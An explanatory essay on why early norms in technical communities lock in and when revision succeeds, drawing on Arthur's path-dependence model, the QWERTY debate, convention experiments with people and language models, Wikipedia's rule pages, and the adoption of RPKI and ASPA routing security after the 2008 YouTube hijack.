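# How early norms in technical communities lock in, and when later revision succeeds

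## What a technical norm is and what it means for one to lock in

A technical norm is a shared expectation about how members of a technical community act, such as how network engineers treat messages from other networks or how long a security researcher waits before publishing a flaw. Members enforce the expectation through approval, exclusion, or refusal to cooperate with people who ignore it. Communities often settle such norms early, while the technology is small and most of the people involved know one another. As the technology grew, members rewrote some of these early norms within a few years, but they still follow others decades later despite serious drawbacks.

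Why the two groups differ is now a practical question for artificial intelligence, where people disagree about whether to settle safety norms early or late. Many of them argue from older technologies. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and found that agreement on norms was a theme in all four. US limits on encryption research worked for a while after 1979, when security agencies and academics had agreed through discussion on what needed review, but the arrangement weakened as that agreement did.

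### Norms, standards, contract terms and laws

A drive in a rented car involves a law, a contract, a technical standard and a norm. The posted speed limit is a law. The clause about returning the car with a full tank is a contract term, which binds only the two parties who signed. The tires fit the wheels because manufacturers follow a technical standard for sizes. Cole (2017) observes in *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* that most American drivers go about five miles an hour over the limit in good conditions. That is a norm. No legislature enacted it, and a driver ticketed for going three miles over the limit cannot use it as a defense in court.

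Electropedia's *standard* (2013) reproduces the official definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A standard becomes a norm only when people expect one another to follow it, and for many standards that never happens.

The expectation has two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and believe others think they ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a widespread habit but not a norm in this sense, because people do it whether or not others do. In *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, McGinnis (2020) describes a norm as stating who must, may or must not do what, and under which conditions. A formal rule adds an "or else", meaning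 a penalty and someone whose job is to impose it. Where only a norm exists, anyone may punish a violation, but no one is assigned to do so.

Laws also come with a procedure for changing them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such procedures secondary rules, or rules about rules. Pomona College's *Primary and secondary rules* gives the example of the article in the US Constitution under which Congress passes a bill and the president signs it. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* summarizes his argument that a society without secondary rules cannot adjust its rules to new situations. Social norms mostly lack such procedures. Technical norms fall in between, because many of them have named authors, a written text and a committee. For example, internet engineers circulate their specifications as open memos called Requests for Comments, but a new memo changes nothing until other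 people install software that follows it.

*Codification* means writing a community norm into law, a contract or a condition of funding. Miners in the California gold rush of the 1850s worked out their own norms for using water. As Cole recounts, state courts recognized those norms in 1853 and 1855, the legislature put them into the civil code in 1872, and they later entered the state constitution. Codification usually gives a norm a *gatekeeper*, an actor that can refuse access, funding or publication to those who do not follow it. A scientific journal can be a gatekeeper without any law, because it can reject papers on its own authority.

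### Four communities and their early norms

The internet consists of separately run networks whose operators must tell one another which addresses each can reach. Lougheed, at Cisco, and Rekhter, at IBM, published the first specification of the protocol operators use for this, *A Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)*, in June 1989. The norm that developed was to accept a neighbor's announcements on trust. The message format had an authentication field, in which zero meant no authentication, but that kind of check identifies the neighbor without establishing whether its announcement is true. APNIC Labs' *A Survey on Securing Inter-Domain Routing Part 1* traces the design to the "mutually trusting environment of the early Internet". The domain name system and the web also began without signatures or encryption.

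Open source developers give away their programs under licenses that express their norms. Richard Stallman, the programmer who founded the free software movement, wrote the GNU General Public License in 1989. Anyone may use, copy and change a program released under it, but whoever distributes a modified version must use the same license and make the source code available, a condition known as copyleft.

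In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some of them feared that an altered microbe might spread and cause cancer in people. As Vermeer recounts, a committee of scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California to decide how research could continue. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that called for laboratories to match their precautions to the estimated hazard of each experiment and not to carry out the most dangerous ones.

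Through the 1990s, people who found security flaws in software disagreed about whom to tell. Some told only the maker, and others posted the details to public mailing lists. In 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a fix. Telling the maker first and the public later was called responsible disclosure and is now called *coordinated disclosure*. The time between telling the maker and telling the public is the *disclosure window*.

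### The four layers of a norm

The disclosure norm has four layers. Its *numbers* are the 45 days. Its *rule* is to tell the maker first and publish afterwards. Its *scope* is the set of flaws it covers, and people can argue about whether that includes flaws in computer chips, medical devices or a company's own website. The last layer is *who may change it*. The CERT Coordination Center could set a window for the reports it handled, but no one could set one for everyone who finds a flaw.

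A community can revise one layer of its rules for years and leave another alone. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishers, herders and irrigators govern shared resources, explained much of the reason. *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance* (1990; CPR stands for common-pool resource) describes every set of rules as nested in another that governs how people may change it. Operational rules cover daily conduct, such as when a farmer may draw water. Collective-choice rules cover how the group makes its operational rules. Constitutional rules cover who may take part in making rules. People change the rules on one level while keeping the deeper level fixed, and deeper changes are usually harder because more expectations depend on the rules being changed. Ostrom gives the example of college sports leagues, which reconsider the rules of play after every season and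 can do so calmly because they aren't also fighting over how the league votes.

A norm's numbers, rule and scope all belong to Ostrom's operational level, while the question of who may change the norm belongs to the two deeper levels. Even at the operational level, some changes are harder than others. When a community changes a number, for example by lengthening a deadline, its members do the same things as before, only later. When it changes the rule, they have to give up an expectation they have relied on, and when it widens the scope, the norm applies to people who never agreed to it. Change at the deepest level is hard for a different reason, which is that people with the authority to change a norm seldom vote to give that authority away. In some communities nobody has it, so a reformer has no one to petition.

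Deeper layers tend to be harder to change, but engineering has exceptions. The 1989 routing specification allotted 16 bits to the number that identifies a network, enough for 65,536 values. The field's width is only a number, which puts it in the shallowest layer. But two routers must read the field at the same width to exchange anything, so engineers could not widen it without changing equipment across the internet. How hard a layer is to change therefore depends on how many people and machines have copied it, as well as on its depth.

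### Lock-in as a cost of leaving

*Lock-in* occurs when members keep to a norm because leaving it is costly, whether or not they would choose it afresh. The cost comes largely from the *installed base*, meaning the people, machines and documents that already depend on the norm. Economists have built formal models of how such costs accumulate. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), the standard survey of these models, adds that lock-in is "seldom absolute". It comes in degrees, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the cost of leaving.

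Lock-in, as defined here, does not depend on a norm's age. Brushing one's teeth is an old habit, but anyone can stop tomorrow regardless of what others do. A data format that a thousand companies adopted last year may already be too expensive for any one of them to abandon. An older norm has had more time to build an installed base, so age is a reason to suspect lock-in, but establishing it still requires evidence of the switching cost.

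Harm alone doesn't end a norm either. Bicchieri points out, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, that corruption may persist even when its costs push a country to the edge of collapse. An official who is the only one to stop taking bribes loses the income without changing the system.

### Telling a good norm from a stuck one

A norm may also last because it is good. From outside, this looks the same as lock-in, since people keep doing the same thing either way. The best-studied dispute over this concerns the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won through small historical accidents and survives although better layouts exist, notably one by August Dvorak. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the evidence against QWERTY is weak and that any disadvantage may be a few percent. Farrell and Klemperer do not settle the dispute,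 but their discussion of it provides several tests that also apply to norms.

Newcomers have nothing to unlearn, so if they freely choose the old norm, that counts in its favor, though less than it seems to. Suppose a typist spends a fifth of the working day typing and QWERTY slows typing by 5 percent. A beginner who learns QWERTY anyway loses 1 percent of output, so sharing a layout with everyone else must be worth at least 1 percent of earnings. The beginner's choice is equally consistent with a good keyboard and a poor one that everybody else uses. The choices of newcomers to a technical community are even weaker evidence, because these newcomers buy existing equipment and learn from people who trained under the old norm.

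A clean-slate comparison gets around this by evaluating the norm and its rivals as if nobody used any of them yet. For keyboards, that means timing typists with equal training on each layout. For a safety precaution, it means measuring the accidents it prevents. Where no one can run the comparison, a norm that stays the same as circumstances change is suspect. The best keyboard layout should differ between languages and over the decades, yet QWERTY and its close variants have prevailed nearly everywhere. Either the layout is remarkably good for many different jobs, or something other than merit keeps it in place.

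A keyboard layout that would be better for people starting fresh may still not be worth switching to now. In a gradual switch, beginners would learn the new layout while trained typists kept the old one, so nobody would retrain, but the two groups could not easily share keyboards. In a coordinated switch, everyone would retrain at once, which would burden people who already type well. Either drawback may outweigh the gain. A norm can therefore be worth keeping even if an alternative would be better if everyone were starting over, and it is then locked in without anyone making a mistake.

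Private interviews offer another kind of evidence about norms, one that isn't available for keyboards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1972 study in which every landlord sampled was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would. Such a group can uphold a norm that few of its members want. If engineers or biologists tell an interviewer that they would drop a norm but that their colleagues never would, much of the difficulty of abandoning it may come from misjudging their colleagues.

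### Revision as a change in practice

*Revision* here means a change in what most of the community does, not only in its written rules. Practice and written rules differ more often than one might expect. Shasta County in California had two different legal rules on whether cattle owners or their neighbors must pay for fences, depending on the part of the county. When the legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how the rules worked there, he found, as Cole reports, that residents shared the costs under a norm of neighborliness and that even local lawyers did not know the law. Amending either legal rule would therefore not have changed what residents did.

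A revision also has to last before it counts as a success. When the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, most people complied at first, and a survey in the first year would have shown the ban working. But drinking soon climbed back toward its old level, and the ban ended in 1933.

For the four communities, the measure is a share, and each share has its own limitation. On the internet, it is the share of traffic or addresses that the newer protections cover. A few very large companies carry much of the traffic, so the share of traffic covered can rise sharply while most operators have done nothing. For licenses, it is the share of projects under a given text, which counts an abandoned hobby program the same as an operating system. For recombinant DNA, it is the share of laboratories working under the guidelines, which is easy to establish for those that take NIH money and hard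 for private ones that do not. For disclosure, it is the share of reports that finders handle in the agreed way, which leaves out flaws that finders sold or kept quiet.

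## Why an early choice becomes costly to leave

Norms such as message formats and reporting procedures become more useful to each member of a community as more members follow them. Economists call this effect *increasing returns*. It can turn a small early lead into a norm that is hard to leave.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how early choices lock in. In an early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where the first cars all arrive at about the same time. The drivers don't care which side of the road they use. At first some keep left and some keep right, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. An event as small as a dog running into the road could affect which side wins. Economists call this *path dependence*, because the outcome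 depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options.

In the model, many adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. A technology's value has a fixed part, which reflects the adopter's taste, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already adopted it. For someone who prefers B, A is worth a + s × (number on A) and B is worth b + s × (number on B), where b is larger than a and s is the value each earlier adopter adds. That person chooses A once A's lead, multiplied by s, exceeds b − a.

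Suppose that everyone values their favorite technology 2 points more than the other, and that each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 points to its value. While neither technology is far ahead, people choose their favorites, and A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each adoption. If the lead reaches 21, it is worth 2.1 points, so even people who prefer B choose A, and from then on the lead can only grow. The same happens in B's favor if B gets 21 ahead. One technology eventually reaches that lead, after about 440 adoptions on average. An observer who knew everyone's tastes, without knowing the order in which people arrived, could predict that one technology would take over but not which one.

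The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A offers its first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 but rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A. The second compares 11 with 8 and also chooses A, as does everyone after, although the third adopter would have received more if the first two had chosen B. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would have steered the first adopter to B. After 100 adoptions of A, the subsidy would have to exceed 102. The published version of the model, Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), describes the resulting path as hard to change with standard taxes or subsidies.

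To keep the model simple, Arthur assumed that adopters choose once, that nobody owns either technology, and that nobody acts strategically. But members of a technical community can agree to change together, and a large company among them can pay or force the others to change. The model is therefore a better guide to communities where nobody is in charge.

### The typewriter keyboard and its critics

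Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the keyboard layout the standard example of such a process. Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. By 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, and the home row of one rival keyboard, DHIATENSOR, could spell more than 70 percent of English words.

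Typists developed touch typing on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s, and it tied the value of a machine to the skills of the people available to operate it. Employers bought machines with the layout that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Makers of other machines could switch layouts cheaply but trained typists could not, so the makers adapted. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

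David's evidence that the industry had settled on "the wrong system" included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, based their reply on typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They also objected more broadly that proven cases of people stuck with an inferior standard are rare. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the critique, accepts that the past influences the future because some things are durable, but disputes that it traps people in choices that no longer make sense. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites a 2009 laboratory study in which the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

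David had already conceded part of this in 1985, when he wrote that his story alone could not establish how common such outcomes are. A second reply follows from Arthur's model. If a technology loses early, nobody improves it, so there may never be a mature rival to compare with the winner. Proven cases would then be rare even if lock-in to inferior standards were common, but believers in lock-in would also lack the evidence they need. A third reply gives up the claim that QWERTY was a mistake. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that the layout was close to the best available solution to a serious but temporary problem in 1873. The layout outlasted the problem, which is path dependence whether or not the layout is poor. The dispute has continued, and Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*,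 count the supposed inefficiency of QWERTY among the misconceptions that David's article established.

On the quality of the keyboard, the critics have the stronger evidence, but trained typists would still find it costly to switch.

### A threshold of 45 percent

A community can stay with a norm even when all of its members would be better off leaving it. Suppose the old system is worth 1 to each user and the new one is worth 3. Each system is worth an additional 10 times the share of the community that uses it, and switching reduces a user's benefit by 1. If x is the share already on the new system, a person who stays gets 1 + 10(1 − x), and a person who switches gets 3 + 10x − 1.

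| Share on the new system | Value of staying | Value of switching, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 2 |
| 25% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 45% | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 12 |

Switching is better than staying when 2 + 10x exceeds 11 − 10x, which happens when x is above 0.45. This threshold is the *critical mass*, the share that must switch before the rest benefit from following. If everyone switched, each person would get 12 instead of 11, even after subtracting the switching cost. But the first person to switch would drop from 11 to 2. To persuade that person, a sponsor would have to offer a reward of more than 9 for switching, or a gatekeeper impose a penalty of more than 9 for staying.

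Newcomers have no switching cost, but even they choose the old system unless more than 40 percent of the community uses the new one. A member who has already switched, and who faces a cost of 1 to switch back, does so only if the new system's share is below 35 percent. Members who switched therefore go back if a campaign stops at 30 percent, but if it stops at 40 percent, existing members stay divided because neither group wants to move.

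### Converters

A *converter* lets users of the old and new systems communicate, as when a program can read and write both file formats. If it works perfectly, everyone gets the full 10 points from the whole community, whichever system they use. Staying is then worth 11 and switching is worth 12, regardless of how many others have switched. There is no longer a threshold, because even the first person to switch gains 1 point.

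An imperfect converter helps little unless it carries most of the value between the two groups. If it carries a fraction q of that value, switching is worthwhile when x exceeds (9 − 10q) / (20(1 − q)). A converter that carries half the value lowers the threshold only from 45 to 40 percent. At 80 percent of the value the threshold is 25 percent, and at 90 percent it reaches zero. Some new systems, such as DNSSEC and secure routing, are meant to reject messages that lack a valid signature. A converter that lets the old messages through also lets through the messages these systems were meant to stop.

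A converter may also make equipment compatible without sparing people the need to retrain. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. Typists didn't have to buy a second machine, but they still had to retrain, and David doubted that many people would use the switch.

### Committed minorities

The people discussed so far switch only when they benefit, but some people push for a change regardless of the harm to themselves. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many such people it takes to overturn a convention. The experiment divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, members met in random pairs, saw a photograph of a face and typed a name for the person in it. Partners each gained ten cents if their names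 matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Participants didn't know how large their group was or which member they were paired with. Each group soon settled on a single name.

Confederates of the researchers then began to enter the same new name every time. In five groups they made up at most 21 percent of the members, and by the last round only 6 percent of the other members, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted it. In one of the five paired comparisons, the group that adopted the new name had only one more confederate than the group that didn't.

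Although participants earn most by using the more common name, a minority of about 25 percent can replace it, probably because people judge what is common from a few recent encounters. In the researchers' model, which they fitted to the data, participants choose the name they have met most often in about their last 12 encounters. Some happen to meet confederates repeatedly and switch, so their next partners see the new name more often. In simulations of large groups, a committed minority of slightly more than 24 percent eventually converts everyone. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* that the threshold rises to 40 percent if people remember their last 100 encounters. If they value the new option twice as much as the old one, less than 10 percent is enough.

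The researchers warn that 25 percent is not a universal value. Trials lasted 45 rounds on average, so the conventions had almost no history, and participants had no equipment to replace and little reason to care which name was adopted. Engineers or biologists with years of experience under a norm may be more like the simulated people with long memories. They also don't meet colleagues at random, and some colleagues matter far more than others.

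Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on that experiment, later helped run a similar game with language models, described in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024). Each group consisted of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two copies picked a letter from a list of ten and scored points if they matched. Each copy's prompt contained its last five results and did not mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, groups settled on a shared letter by about round 15, and the fourth took longer. Some letters won more often than others, even for models whose copies showed no preference when tested alone.

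The researchers then reduced the list to two letters and added copies that always used the less common letter. The share of such copies needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2 percent with Llama-3-70B to 67 percent with Llama-2-70b. These two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Llama-3-70B groups had twice as many members and shorter memories. Letters that won more often in the first place were also harder to dislodge. Groups of Llama-3.1 copies abandoned the weaker letter even when no copies were committed to the other one.

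The sociologists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may be reproducing the game's known ending from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that when they asked the models about the setup, every response described a game against one opponent. A copy that followed the best strategy for that game would keep its first successful letter, and different pairs would then get stuck on different letters. If the ending were memorized, a minority also could not reverse the result. This answers the charge of memorization well, but it doesn't show how far the thresholds apply to norms with real stakes. The thresholds also vary enormously, which is a reason not to apply any single percentage from one community to another.

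### Costs that remain when everyone can communicate

Leaving can be costly even when people don't need to match each other. If switching in the worked example cost 3 instead of 1, everyone would stay where they were even with a perfect converter, because the new system is only 2 points better. Much of this kind of cost comes from past investment, because people can keep using a skill they already have at no further expense but would have to pay to learn a new one. The money already spent on training or equipment is not a reason to stay, since it is gone whether they switch or not.

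Training also passes the norm on to newcomers. Schools teach what employers already use, so each year's newcomers arrive with an investment in the old norm and replace older members who retire. David points out that employers had little incentive to retrain typists, who could take their new skill to another firm, and that the wartime Navy finally ran the retraining experiment.

Written rules also make a norm harder to change because they cite one another. If a contract, a training manual and a funding rule all refer to the same norm, whoever changes it has to check all three, even when nobody objects to the change.

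Finally, the people who decide whether to change the rules have often done well under them. They may act in good faith, since they know the rules best and have watched earlier proposals fail. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, describe entrenched leadership and deep inequalities in many volunteer-run online projects. Elsewhere, many people can refuse a change, as in software projects where many contributors each own part of the code and a new license may need their consent.

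### Wikipedia's early rules

Wikipedia offers unusually good data on the last two forces because it records every change to its rules. Editors write these rules on pages that other editors can change. Editors can enforce policies and guidelines, while essays only give advice.

Heaberlin and DeDeo (2015), in *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network*, mapped 1,976 pages about norms in the English edition and the 17,235 links between them. They measured each page's centrality, which is the chance that a reader who follows links at random will land on it. The pages' centrality in 2001 correlated with their centrality in 2015 at 0.87, where 1 would mean a perfect match. All twenty of the most central pages in 2015 existed by the end of 2006, and eleven dated from before 2004, when Wikipedia had less than 3 percent of its peak number of active editors. Many early pages remained obscure, however,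 so age alone did not make a page important.

The other study, *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), looked at attempts to change the rules. In 2005, the community accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies and guidelines, or 12 percent. In 2006 it accepted 24 of 348, or 7 percent. The acceptance rate then stayed at about 7.5 percent, but the number of proposals fell every year, to 16 in 2011. The study also analyzed 120,535 edits to the rule pages. Editors were more likely to undo such edits in later years, and more likely to undo those of newer colleagues, so newcomers had less and less success in changing the rules that others could enforce. The increase over the years almost disappeared for essays, which give advice but can't be enforced.

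The same pattern appears on other wikis. The Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) describes a replication on 769 wikis besides Wikipedia, in which newer editors were also more likely to have their edits to policy pages undone as a site got older. The change happened in different years on different wikis, so outside events such as the rise of Facebook are an unlikely cause. The University of Washington (2025) reports that successful sites of this kind tend to grow steeply, then receive gradually less new content after five to seven years. Rules may therefore become harder to change as part of a more general aging process.

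Heaberlin and DeDeo's results show persistence but not lock-in. A page can keep its links while editors rewrite its text. The researchers also suggest that the earliest editors may have known best, or that the people who joined were those who liked the rules. Either would produce the same stable network without anyone wanting to leave it.

Halfaker and colleagues come closer to showing lock-in, because they measured resistance to attempts at change. But they did not grade the quality of edits to the rules, so a rejected edit may have been a bad one. The fall in proposals is also ambiguous, since editors may have given up or the existing rules may have covered most of what they needed. Neither study measures whether editors' everyday conduct matched the written rules.

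Later rules could also become central. Editors tightened the rules on biographies of living people after well-publicized cases of libel. The page setting out those rules dates only from December 2005, but by 2015 it was the fifth most central page of all.

Comparing Wikipedia's language editions could better show whether rules last because they were chosen early or because they work well. There were 291 editions at the time of Heaberlin and DeDeo's study, each largely free to write its own rules. If editions that faced similar problems started with different rules and kept them, early choice would be a more plausible explanation than merit. Researchers could then interview editors in those editions to find out whether they would choose the same rules again.

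## Routing and domain names: security that needs others to adopt it

Engineers have designed digital signatures for the routes that networks announce to one another and for the answers that computers get when they look up a domain name. Networks and computers originally took both on trust. Each system needs one party to publish a signed record and another to check it, so neither party gains much by acting alone. Network operators have nonetheless made much progress in checking routes, while most owners of domain names still don't sign their records.

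### How networks find each other

Every network on the internet has a number and holds one or more blocks of addresses. Engineers indicate a block's size with a number after a slash, and a larger number means a smaller block. A /22 contains 1,024 addresses, a /24 contains 256 and a /25 contains 128.

Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), a network announces its block to its neighbors along with its own number. A neighbor that accepts the announcement adds its own number and passes it on. When the announcement reaches a distant router, these numbers give the full path back to the network that first made it, the *origin*. A router often receives several paths to the same block and uses the shortest, unless the router's owner has set other preferences. If it receives announcements for blocks of different sizes that contain the same address, it follows the one for the smallest block. This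 lets a network send part of its traffic another way, but it also lets anyone draw traffic away from a block's holder by announcing a smaller block inside it.

Nothing in an announcement proves that the origin holds the addresses, or that the networks on the list passed it along. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, writes in *Network protocols and their use* (2019) that operators first deployed BGP when the internet had fewer than 500 networks and 10,000 blocks. In a group that small, an operator who saw a false route could probably find the person responsible and call them. By 2019 the protocol carried nearly a million blocks. Huston credits its long life to the way announcements travel from neighbor to neighbor, which lets operators add a new feature without the whole internet switching on the same day.

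### The hijack of YouTube's addresses

In February 2008 Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube over a video it considered offensive. NANOG's *YouTube Hijacked* (2008), a presentation to North American network operators, reconstructs what followed. Pakistan Telecom apparently set its own routers to discard traffic for 208.65.153.0/24, the 256 addresses that included YouTube's web servers. That alone would have affected only Pakistan, but the company also announced the addresses to one of its providers, PCCW Global, as if they were its own.

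RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, by the European address registry, gives the timeline for 24 February, in Universal Time:

- At 18:47 PCCW passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet. YouTube was announcing the surrounding block of 1,024 addresses, so routers preferred Pakistan Telecom's smaller one. Less than three minutes later, by NANOG's count, 97 networks carried the false route.
- At 20:07 YouTube announced the same 256 addresses. Routers now had two routes to blocks of equal size, and those with a shorter path to Pakistan kept sending traffic there.
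- At 20:18 YouTube announced the two halves of the block separately, as 128 addresses each. Every router that heard these announcements returned to YouTube, but many never heard them. In a later snapshot, 105 of the routers that report to RIPE NCC had a route to the block of 256 and only 21 had one to a block of 128.
- At 21:01 PCCW withdrew the routes that originated with Pakistan Telecom, and the hijack ended.

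PCCW could have stopped the false route at the start by accepting only announcements for blocks that its customer held. *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, on the industry news site CircleID, describes the underlying problem as "transitive trust". Other networks accepted the route from PCCW, which had accepted it from Pakistan Telecom. PCCW would have had to pay for the filter, while YouTube and its users suffered from its absence. Advice alone has done little to fix this kind of mismatch. Huston gives the example of a recommendation to filter out packets with forged source addresses, which operators ignored about as widely in 2019 as they had twenty years earlier.

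### Checking the origin of a route

Engineers had begun work on a more general remedy about two years before the hijack. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the registry that allocates a block of addresses gives the holder a certificate, which the holder uses to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). The ROA lists the block, the number of the network that may announce it and, optionally, the smallest piece of the block that the network may announce separately. The regional registries began offering the system around 2011.

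In *route origin validation*, other networks check routes against these records. CNNIC's *RPKI部署指南* (2025), a deployment guide from China's national address registry, describes the procedure. The router first looks for records that cover the announced block. If there are none, the route is unknown. If at least one record matches both the origin and the size of the block, the route is valid. If records exist but none matches, it is invalid. Networks that enforce the check drop invalid routes and usually keep unknown ones. A separate server verifies the signatures and sends routers a plain list of results, which addresses a concern from 2008 that cryptography would overload them.

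If YouTube had signed a record in 2008 allowing only its own network, number 36561, to announce the block of 1,024 addresses, and only as a whole, PCCW could have automatically rejected Pakistan Telecom's announcement. That announcement came from the wrong network, number 17557, and was for a block of the wrong size. YouTube's emergency announcements of smaller blocks would also have been invalid until it signed new records for them.

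Networks can adopt origin validation gradually because it rejects only routes that contradict a signed record and keeps those that no record covers. Every network that checks routes protects a holder who signs early, even if no other holder has signed. In 2019 Huston expected efforts to secure routing to keep failing, partly because signatures can mark only good routes, so an operator cannot treat the rest as bad until everybody signs. This is correct for an operator that accepts only valid routes. By CNNIC's figures, such an operator would have lost routes to nearly half of the internet's address space in September 2025.

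### Forged paths and ASPA records

Origin validation checks only the origin end of the path. If the size of the block matched YouTube's record, Pakistan Telecom could have passed the check by putting YouTube's number there and its own next to it, as if the two networks were neighbors. The forged route would then have competed with the real one on path length and attracted some of the traffic. If YouTube's record also permitted smaller blocks, Pakistan Telecom could have forged a route to one that YouTube wasn't announcing and attracted nearly all of that block's traffic. The Chinese guide therefore recommends that holders authorize only the blocks they announce.

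Huston concluded in APNIC's *What drives technology adoption in the Internet?* (2020) that origin checks make a hijack "only marginally more difficult for the attacker". That is a reasonable objection for deliberate attacks, but the checks can catch accidents like the Pakistani announcement, because someone who misconfigures a router doesn't forge a path. They don't catch route leaks, another common accident, in which a customer takes routes learned from one provider and announces them to another. The origin is still correct, but traffic flows through a network that may not be able to carry it.

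Newer records address both problems. In an Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a network signs a list of its providers, the networks that carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. When a route arrives from a customer, a router uses these lists to check that each hop in the path leads from a network to one of that network's own providers (Zhang, 2026, *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*). If YouTube had signed a list without Pakistan Telecom on it, PCCW could have rejected the forged path at its first hop. If a network has signed no list, the hop is unknown and the route passes.

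Adoption is at an early stage. The number of networks with an ASPA record rose from 87 at the end of 2024 to 556 a year later, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), and Zhang counted 4,136 on 16 November 2026. By comparison, 52,661 networks appeared as authorized origins in ROAs at the end of 2025. The gaps matter most among big providers. Of the 15 networks that others most often list as a provider, nine have no ASPA record of their own. One of them is Hurricane Electric, which 621 networks list as a provider. An attacker could forge a path that runs through Hurricane Electric to one of its real customers, and a router would have no record to check the hop above Hurricane Electric against.

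### What drove coverage to 70 percent

The data company IPinfo reported in *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (October 2026) that 70.3 percent of the address blocks announced on the internet had valid routes, up from 54.0 percent a year before. The share had grown by three or four points in each of the two preceding years. This figure counts every block equally, whether it has 256 addresses or a million. IPinfo also counted addresses in IPv4, the older address format.

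| Share with a valid route | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, worldwide | 54.0% | 70.3% |
| IPv4 addresses, worldwide | 53.1% | 65.0% |
| IPv4 addresses, outside China | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| IPv4 addresses, China | 3.7% | 83.0% |

China accounts for almost 60 percent of the worldwide gain in addresses. Outside China, the share rose by about five points, slightly less than the year before, so the jump doesn't look like a community passing critical mass.

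*China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network monitoring company Kentik, traces the change to CNNIC, which began publishing records for the country's major internet providers in April 2026. Between 1 April and 20 July, the number of authorizations from CNNIC rose from 2,336 to 95,535. Each record can authorize many blocks, and a single record for China Mobile's main network accounted for almost 20,000 of these authorizations. Preparations had started by October 2025, the date of a guide that CNNIC wrote with China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom. The guide presents routing security as a matter of national sovereignty and warns that networks without RPKI may be distrusted or cut off abroad.

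Registries elsewhere have approached their members individually. Indonesia's coverage rose from 66 to 90 percent, according to APNIC's *Three of the best* (2025). MANRS's *Routing Security SIG at APRICOT 2026, Jakarta, Indonesia* describes the national registry's "carrot and stick" approach. The registry built a simple tool for creating records, awarded badges to members who used it, and emailed those whose announcements were still unprotected.

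All of these percentages measure signing. A signed record protects nobody until other networks reject the routes that contradict it, and China's figures do not show how many Chinese networks do so. IPinfo estimated enforcement worldwide by counting how many of the routers that feed two public archives could see each route. A typical valid route was visible to 596 routers, a typical route without a record to 595, and a typical invalid route to two. Some of that gap may exist because many invalid routes are small fragments of larger blocks that some networks would ignore anyway, but it is so wide that enforcement must account for much of it.

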